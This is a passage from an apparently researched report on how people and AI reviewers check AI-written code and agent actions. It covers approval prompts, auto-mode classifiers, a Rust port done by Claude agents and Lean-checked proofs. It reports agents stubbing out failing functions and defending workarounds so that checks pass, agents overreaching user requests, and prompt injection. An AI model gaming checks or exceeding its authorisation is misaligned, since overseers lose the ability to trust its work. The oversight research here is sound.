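The code did not get worse by the available measures. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 per cent to 85, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week of merging a labelled pull request of their own. They were also more likely, by nearly the same margin, to open a new feature, because developers who used AI were busier.

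Quality may have held. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, and many of the lost human reviews may have been of little use. But defects may also have gone unnoticed. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality if the people or bots deciding on merges have become more lenient, and a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. Developers who can write a fix in minutes may also prefer patching a fault to reverting the change. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

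A rough calculation shows why we can't use the revert rate to choose between the readings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review with a written comment catches half of all serious errors and a silent approval catches none. Human review would then have removed 19.5 per cent of serious errors before the change and 10.5 per cent after it. If nothing else changed, the average pull request would contain about 11 per cent more serious errors after review, an increase that could easily not show up in the revert rate. The number of serious errors entering the product would have more than tripled, mostly because the company was merging much more code.

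Under the same assumptions, AI reviewers would not have to be very good to make up the loss. If they catch errors independently of people, they would need to remove only about 15 per cent of the serious errors in the changes they review. If human reviews with comments catch 80 per cent of errors instead of half, that figure rises to about 25 per cent.

Better data could distinguish between the readings. The company could draw a random sample of merged changes from before and after the target, and have experienced engineers test and read them without knowing which period each came from or who had reviewed it. If quality held, the two groups should contain serious errors at about the same rate. The company could also trace each outage and security fault to the change that introduced it, allowing every change the same length of time to fail. The most informative test would be to send a careful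 reviewer a random half of the changes that were about to skip human review.

Random assignment matters because companies choose which changes to exempt from human review. At Meta, a system called RADAR automatically approves low-risk changes, and developers reverted those changes a third as often as others, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). Because RADAR selects changes that look safe, the lower rate is evidence that it selects well, but weak evidence about whether automatic review is as good as human review of the same change.

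### How volume weakens review

Two studies based entirely on self-reports help to explain why review declines. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort the claims in 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then built a causal theory from them by hand. The second study's sources over-represent enthusiasts and companies with something to sell, and AI systems may have written some of the posts.

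Volume is the most common complaint. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Developers in another survey, discussed in the next section, said much the same about reading code line by line.

The changes have also grown. Sixty per cent of respondents said they now saw overly large pull requests more often than before, while 13 per cent said they saw them less often. The reviewer of a large change has to work out how its parts affect one another and the surrounding code. An AI system can add another thousand lines with almost no effort from the author, but the reviewer still has to read them all.

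Reviewers can also no longer rely on authors to explain their changes, as they could before AI. Forty-nine per cent said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said less often. Interviewees described authors who answered that the AI had done it and they had left it like that. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read partly by who wrote the code, but one interviewee said that he now had to examine every pull request as if an intern had written it. Written descriptions have improved, though, with far more respondents saying that missing context had become rarer than saying it had become more common. A reviewer may therefore read a fluent AI-written explanation of a change that the person who submitted it doesn't understand.

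Pressure to ship also affects reviews. In the survey, 42 per cent said they felt pressed to review faster more often than before, and 13 per cent less often. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry. The target at the company that He and colleagues studied could also push engineers to review faster, since it counted their own merged pull requests and gave no credit for reviewing anyone else's. Forty-seven per cent of those surveyed said their reviews were less thorough than they had wanted more often than before, and 19 per cent said this happened less often.

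In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the team members' expertise and how the team organises review. Their data from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, supports some caution about predicting decline. In mid-2025 more than half of merged pull requests by coding agents had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen most of the way to the 14 per cent usual for human-written ones. They warn that such results can reverse with reasonable changes in method, such as whether the person who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a result from open-source AI projects that also depends on the method. Pull requests with traces of AI use typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared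 when contributors were weighted so that the most prolific did not dominate.

A project can review more of its changes and still review each one less carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth, and the people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

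The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people stop looking hard after many uneventful reviews. But they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the year. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and less to comment on. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience, but did not find the shift towards low-effort wording that its researchers had expected from habituation.

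Reviewers describe themselves quite differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI pull requests. Sixty-one per cent said they required more evidence for AI code. If doubts remained, 44 per cent said they would block an AI pull request, and 19 per cent would block a human one. This result and the one from the GitHub records can both be true, because the survey covered different people at a later date. But what people say in a survey is poor evidence of how they review when many pull requests are waiting.

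### How OpenAI's code reviewer works

If people cannot read all the code that AI systems write, other AI systems could read it for them. An early attempt was CriticGPT, a model OpenAI presented in June 2024 to help people find mistakes in ChatGPT's code, which OpenAI's later code reviewer superseded. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) credits CriticGPT with shaping the later reviewer's methods but says it suited simpler tasks and was not practical to deploy. The later reviewer can search the whole project and run code, while most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code.

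Suppose a developer submits the bill-splitting function from the previous section in a pull request. The reviewer reads the changed lines and the description, then searches the project for other code that uses the function. It finds an invoicing program that assumes the shares add up to the bill. To test that assumption, it runs the function on $10.00 and three people, and the shares add up to $9.99. It can now identify the faulty line, the input that exposes the fault and the program that will go wrong. A reviewer that saw only the function might also have suspected a rounding problem, but it could not have known whether anything depended on the missing cent.

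The reviewer then has to decide whether the finding is worth a developer's time. Trębacz and colleagues want it to report findings for which this sum is high:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would cost $500, checking a reviewer's comment takes $20 of a developer's time, and a false alarm does another $30 of damage. A finding is then worth reporting if the chance that it is correct exceeds about 9 per cent. False alarms may do more damage, because developers who receive many of them start to ignore the reviewer. If each one does $300 of damage, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The reviewer should then withhold findings that are 30 per cent likely to be correct, even though some of them will be real bugs.

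OpenAI accepted that trade-off deliberately. It puts precision, the share of comments that are correct, ahead of recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer finds 70 per cent of serious errors but is so noisy that developers act on only 40 per cent of its correct comments. It removes 28 per cent of the errors. A reviewer that finds 50 per cent, and gets developers to act on 80 per cent of its correct comments, removes 40 per cent. Teams can shift the balance through written project instructions, asking for only the most certain and critical faults or for everything the reviewer suspects. During training, where no developer has to read the complaints, OpenAI accepts more false alarms in order to catch as much as possible.

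### Results in use

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments, and more than 80 per cent of the reactions people left on them were positive. The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests that OpenAI's agent Codex had written entirely, and 46 per cent of those comments led to a change. All these figures come from OpenAI, which offers the reviewer as part of Codex.

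They show that developers find the comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. A change made in response to a comment also doesn't prove that the comment was right. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described AI comments that made no sense but sounded plausible, so code authors followed them and introduced new problems. Developers also dismiss comments that are right. Trębacz (2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*) recalled in a talk on the OpenAI reviewer that she had dismissed comments on her own code and discovered only after an hour's work that they were correct. OpenAI also reports fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but gives no numbers.

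An independent test on newer models better measures how often AI reviewers miss bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that people had found and fixed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI reviewers to inspect that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments on 71.9 per cent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so on 47.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2 per cent of those found only afterwards.

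The second figure matters more for replacing human review, because human reviewers had already missed those bugs. But the test can count only bugs that somebody eventually found, and AI reviewers may be worse at finding the ones that nobody has noticed.

These results make it plausible that AI reviewers offset the lost human reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied, but they don't establish it. The study ended in April 2026, before Claude Opus 5 was released. If the company's AI reviewers found 48 per cent of serious bugs and developers fixed half of those, the reviews would have removed 24 per cent of serious bugs, near the upper end of the 15 to 25 per cent needed in the earlier calculation. But the company's code is private, and Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did much worse on 800 tasks from private industrial projects, with scores falling by up to 25.5 points.

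People who use AI to review code don't report that it has made keeping up easier. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent said it had made them faster, but those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up. This doesn't mean that AI review adds to the difficulty, because heavy workloads probably drive people to adopt it. More than half said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried that often that their own review had been inadequate after relying on AI. Trębacz says that people were already starting to rely on the OpenAI reviewer to verify code, and warns that they could take its approval to mean that the code is safe to deploy. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier controlled experiment in which AI reviews drew expert developers'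 attention to the places they flagged. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

Another weakness is that the same model may write the code and review it. OpenAI's writer and reviewer are both part of Codex, so a misunderstanding that produces a bug could also hide it from the reviewer. With small computing budgets, the reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. A model could also learn to write code that its own reviewer won't flag, though OpenAI had seen no sign that review was becoming less effective. AI reviewers can be misled even when they don't share a model with the author. Some of the reviewers Yang and colleagues tested relied on an inaccurate description of the change, and Ryan Greenblatt describes reviewers being misled in his account of AI-run research, which a later section covers.

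### What AI review needs from code

Parts of this remedy could work in almost any field. An AI reviewer can read a contract or a research paper cheaply and at any hour, and its makers can still choose precision over recall. Other parts rely on properties of software.

Most obviously, code can be run, so a reviewer can test its suspicion before reporting it, and the author can quickly confirm the finding by trying the same input. Where nobody can run the work, each comment takes longer to check. In the earlier example, if checking a comment costs $200 instead of $20 and a false alarm still does $30 of damage, the reviewer should report a fault only when it is at least 43 per cent sure, compared with 9 per cent before. If the fault would cost $5,000, though, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. An AI reviewer designed on OpenAI's principle would therefore report less where mistakes are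 cheap and comments are hard to check, but could report a great deal where mistakes are ruinous.

How much the reviewers depend on running code is uncertain. OpenAI found that its model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had both the whole project and the ability to run code, but it did not report the effect of each separately. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7 per cent of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9 per cent. Both spent most of their other turns reading and searching. A single run can settle a question that many searches left open, so these shares may understate the value of running code. Still, they suggest that much of an AI reviewer's work is reading and searching that it could do on any large body of text.

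That work requires the relevant facts to be in the text. A software project contains nearly all the code that a change can affect, and searching for a function's name finds most of the places that use it. Tasks from private projects, where more of the necessary knowledge is elsewhere, had far more bugs that nobody could recognise from the changed lines alone, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance to this. Developers in the study by Newman and colleagues likewise blamed wrong AI comments on unwritten project knowledge, and some of their teams had started documenting it for the AI systems. The problem would be much worse in a field where the deciding facts are in a client's memory or a patient's body.

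Software projects also keep the records needed to test a reviewer. Yang and colleagues could build their test because projects store every change, the discussion around it and the later fix, and a standard tool shows which earlier change last touched each faulty line. OpenAI can see within days whether an author acted on a review comment. To test an AI reviewer of legal advice or medical notes, an organisation would first have to find past mistakes and work out which document introduced each one, and many mistakes may never have been discovered.

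## Code and actions: what the same developers check

The human and AI reviewers in the previous section checked code. A coding agent also takes actions while it works, and their effects may never appear in the code. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the missing cent in the bill-splitting function. Along the way, the agent installs a package from the internet, opens a settings file that contains the password to the customer database, and deletes a folder of what looks like old test data. The pull request shows four changed lines. A reviewer could not learn from them that the package was malicious or that the folder held the only copy of last year's invoices.

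Coding agents can ask the user for permission, called action approval, before taking such steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default in March 2026 Claude Code asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Approval takes one click, or perhaps half a minute if the user reads the command and works out what it will do.

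Approving an action differs from reviewing code. A reviewer can return to code later, run the tests and revert the change. A person approving an action has to predict its effects, usually in the middle of other work. Reverting a pull request also can't undo some actions, such as deleting a database.

### What developers say they approve

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about both checking code and approving actions (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked how often each person approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside services. For at least one type, 64 per cent gave one of those answers.

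| Developers who | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| reviewed less of it carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| knew of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The shares for the separate types imply that developers who approved at least one type of action without studying it did so for about three of the seven types on average. The "at least one type" figure alone doesn't show this, since it would also include a developer who approved only web searches that way.

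The difference between 61 and 67 per cent could easily be chance. The survey is too small to show that careful code review makes no difference to action approval, and its margin of error allows for a fairly large effect in either direction. It does show that many people who say they review code carefully are not careful about actions. However, developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four types of action without checking, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

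More surprisingly, people who knew of incidents approved actions less carefully, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. Awareness may not cause carelessness, since a developer who approves nearly everything has more chances to see an agent do something alarming. But knowing about the risks was not enough to make people read the prompts. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did.

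These answers are all self-reported, and respondents who said they review code "carefully" may have overstated their care. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate, and half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. If they review code less carefully than they said, the difference between how they check code and how they check actions is smaller than it looks.

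The sample was not random either. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and the paid-survey site Prolific, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They dropped 251 for taking under 13 minutes, which may have removed some honest fast readers along with bots and people who only wanted the $6 reward. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels. The researchers also did not ask about allowlists, which let users approve chosen commands in advance. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible.

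### From approving to watching

Usage records avoid the bias that arises when developers describe their own habits too favourably. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

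Anthropic cites these two trends as evidence for the shift from approving to watching described in the first section. New users rarely need to interrupt because they have already approved each step. On this reading, experienced users are still supervising. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene, but not necessarily approving every action.

Part of the trend may come from comparing different people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

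The second set of figures comes from software that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks, and in 67 per cent on complex ones such as writing a compiler. One possible reason for the lower figure is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude classified individual tool calls, so the figures do not capture whether somebody reviewed the result afterwards. They also count any form of human involvement, which is a much weaker standard than checking the action.

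Neither these figures nor the reasons for interrupting show how many errors users missed. A user who stopped nearly every serious mistake could have an interruption rate of 9 per cent, but so could one who stopped only a tenth of them while the agent made ten times as many. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

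Watching an agent also works better for some mistakes than for others. A user who sees the agent misunderstand the task can stop it a minute later and lose little, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65 per cent had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Only 20 per cent kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so many of the others would have had trouble finding out later what they had missed.

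### One dangerous command among many

Measuring a detection rate requires planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They caught about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

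The same experiment tested auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. Combining the two checks would have helped very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in human approval looking bad. The testers also had little reason to care, because they were working in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command would have destroyed nothing of theirs. Developers guarding their own files would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent, though how much more is unknown. The testers' lack of a stake in the code explains the decline over a session less well, since they had no stake at the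 beginning either.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. The company reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking. But even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if only one command in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, and people were not randomly assigned to a mode.

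Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode's classifier, even if it works as reported, would still have allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Fewer than 0.1 per cent succeeded even without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models.

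### Why people might approve without reading

Fatigue fits the evidence on permission requests well. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

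Even a user who reads the prompt may not learn what the command will do. For example, *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval works.

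A more reassuring explanation for careless approvals is that some developers run their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent away from the rest of the machine and, often, from the internet. Someone who has set one up has already limited the damage an agent can do and can reasonably stop reading prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox protects the user only if it is configured correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxes also probably don't explain most of the careless approvals. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents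 more autonomy approved more actions without close review, but were no more likely to use safeguards.

Perhaps most actions aren't worth checking. Under the condition from the first section, a check is worthwhile when *p·d·L* exceeds *c*. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, close reading catches half of those, and a dangerous command does $200 of damage. Reading each prompt then saves 10 cents on average, but it costs 33 cents if it takes 20 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. A sensible developer would stop reading. If a dangerous command could do $20,000 of damage, reading would save $10 and be worth the time. These figures are invented, but only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls Anthropic classified appeared to be irreversible, which supports the idea that grave actions are rare.

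Developers seem to sort requests by risk to some extent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Wu and colleagues' respondents were most careful about secrets, yet one in five still often let secrets be read without closely reviewing the request. Low stakes can explain many unread prompts, but not those involving secrets or safety-critical systems. Respondents who worked on such systems had more to lose, so they should have been reading more closely.

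### The same people with a harder check

Comparing how the same developers review code and approve actions varies the check while holding the person and the field constant, which a comparison between programmers and lawyers can't do. Differences in training or professional rules therefore cannot explain why one developer studies a diff and then approves a command unread. Anthropic's remark that software is unusually easy to supervise applies to finished code, but much less to a request to run a command.

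This modestly supports the premise that people do not make up for harder checking by checking more. Developers who carefully reviewed code could have been equally careful about actions, but most reported that for some actions they were not. The support would be stronger if difficulty were the only difference, but requests to act also arrive far more often than pull requests, interrupt other work and are nearly always harmless. A court filing or a diagnosis is hard to check but has none of those features.

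An experiment outside software suggests that they matter a great deal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action as it came up, while another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something.

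The rules were meant to settle decisions in advance, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. In this group, a person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Judging from the counts, the group blocked about 40 per cent of overreaching actions. The group that decided case by case blocked 20 percentage points more, or about 60 per cent.

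Laypeople refused well over half of the actions they should have refused, while professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about one in seven. The two experiments are too different to show that laypeople are better supervisors. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each describing the action for a non-specialist, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. The testers had to notice one bad command in a long run of good ones. If such differences can outweigh professional experience, a lawyer who checks one AI-written brief a week may be more alert than a developer on the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, even though the brief is harder to check.

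## Where the specification is nearly complete: a ported program and machine-checked proofs

The bill-splitting function lost a cent because nobody had written down that the shares must add up to the bill. In some projects, nearly every such rule exists before the work begins, and people have accepted very large pieces of AI work after reading only part of them.

### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript and its close relative TypeScript. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would take three engineers about a year. In May 2026 he used copies of Claude to do it in 11 days, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*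 (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun five months earlier and employs Sumner, so the post is also advertising for Claude.

A port has to do what the old program did, so running the old program can settle questions that a request for a new feature leaves open. Anyone unsure how Bun should handle an odd input can check what the Zig version does. Bun's tests supplied the other part of the specification. They are TypeScript programs, so they work whichever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system, the suite compares actual and expected results nearly 1.4 million times.

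Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. About 50 workflows, or scripted loops of agents, did the rest. Typically, one agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewing agents did not see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner merged the code after every test had passed on six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

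The reviewing agents found faults that the compiler had allowed. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to a library to close later, but released the block immediately. The library would have kept using the released memory, then released it again. The process also needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

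Sumner read the porting guide, watched the workflows' output and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original, but doesn't say how much. The merged change added just over a million lines, which would take one person about a working year to read at 500 lines an hour, so careful human reading can have covered only a small part. The model usage before the merge, for both translation and AI review, would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. That figure excludes the years of work that had gone into the tests.

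### What got past the checks

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the old version did not have), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One example involved assertions, which programmers use to state what they expect to be true at some point in a program. In Zig, code inside Bun's assertions always ran, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose drops that code from the version that users receive. One assertion contained code that registered a file so that a web page would refresh when the file changed. After the port, this feature worked in developers' debugging builds but sometimes failed for users.

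In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. When real projects exceeded the new limit, they also hit an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

Nineteen regressions amount to one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, a low rate, but the count stopped six weeks before the first stable release on 20 August. The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), list more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. Many were old faults, so the total doesn't measure porting errors. Tero Piirainen, a developer who had switched his own projects to Bun, complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* of repeated delays and more than 5,000 open pull requests, but he has no data on defects either.

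Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, which Willison confirmed by finding 563 Rust file names inside the program. Prisma, which runs Bun in its hosting service, tried the same script on both versions and saw a memory leak only in the Zig one. After the merge, the Bun team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed 100 billion random inputs to the parts of Bun that read files, which led to about 15 pull requests.

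Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the tests had not kept bugs out of the Zig code, and asks why anyone should trust them with a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Kelley had fallen out with the Bun team, and AI agents did review every line, but he is right that the tests have the same gaps in either language. All 19 regressions must have got through those gaps, since the merged code passed every test. Still, the tests had less to catch than they would have in new code, because a bug carried over from the Zig version leaves users no worse off. The checks had to catch only differences between the two programs, which reviewers could compare file by file.

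Even this specification contained accidental requirements. One test passed only if Bun reported an error on a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

### A parser whose author rarely reads the code

In *Software 2.0*, Aaron Stannard describes going further with a much smaller program, ShellSyntaxTree, which splits typed commands into their parts. His AI assistant, Netclaw, uses it to recognise commands the user has already approved, so it doesn't have to ask again. If ShellSyntaxTree splits a command wrongly, Netclaw may run something that nobody approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations, yet Stannard rarely reads ShellSyntaxTree's code and lets agents work on it unattended for days.

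Stannard gives three reasons why this works. First, the program has a narrow job. It describes a command's structure without judging whether the command is safe, and it reports commands that are too complex to analyse instead of guessing. Second, it is quick to check, because a collection of several thousand commands with known correct results runs in under a minute. Third, Stannard also owns Netclaw, so he finds mistakes when the program is in use and adds them to the collection. He spends his own time on specifications and examples, and on checking whether the program is convenient to use and whether Netclaw asks for unnecessary approvals.

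Stannard calls this verification rather than testing because it tries to be exhaustive. But there is no limit to the commands people can type, so several thousand examples are still a sample. He also says he doesn't know the two command languages thoroughly, so a wrong answer in the collection might go unnoticed. He reports regressions without saying how many. He doesn't offer the project as a model for software in general. He thinks developers should read most AI-written code, because programs that handle personal data, passwords and outside systems are hard to check affordably.

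### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics has a stricter check. In Lean, a proof assistant, people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b k m : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
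```

The first three lines are the statement that, for whole numbers where *a* is twice *k* and *b* is twice *m*, some *n* exists for which *a* + *b* is twice *n*. The last line is the proof. It sets *n* to *k* + *m*, replaces *a* with 2*k* and *b* with 2*m*, and multiplies out 2(*k* + *m*) to show that the two sides are equal.

Lean first looks up the exact definition of every symbol in the statement. It then expands shorthand such as "rw" (short for "rewrite") into a full chain of elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel checks each inference, confirming that the rule exists, that its conditions hold at that point and that the conclusion follows. For instance, the kernel accepts that some *n* exists only if it has both a particular number and a proof that the number works. Finally, it compares what the chain has proved with the original statement and rejects the proof if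 they don't match. This is a very strict form of type checking, in which the statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type.

An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step, but Lean flags every gap. In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten new results, and Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contained no "sorry".

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, nobody has to read it or trust whoever wrote it. The proof also covers every case, unlike a test suite. But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. If the example were missing the last "2 *", the theorem would be only that *a* + *b* equals some number, which is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it under the name "even_add_even".

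Other mistakes are harder to see. A theorem about all numbers above 5 and below 3 is easy to prove, whatever it claims, because there are no such numbers. Lean also defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula in Lean can mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. A research-level statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and an expert has to confirm that each matches the ordinary mathematical idea. This takes effort, but the expert reads perhaps a page instead of a hundred.

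### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

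A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting some of their proofs and claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if anyone had formalised it.

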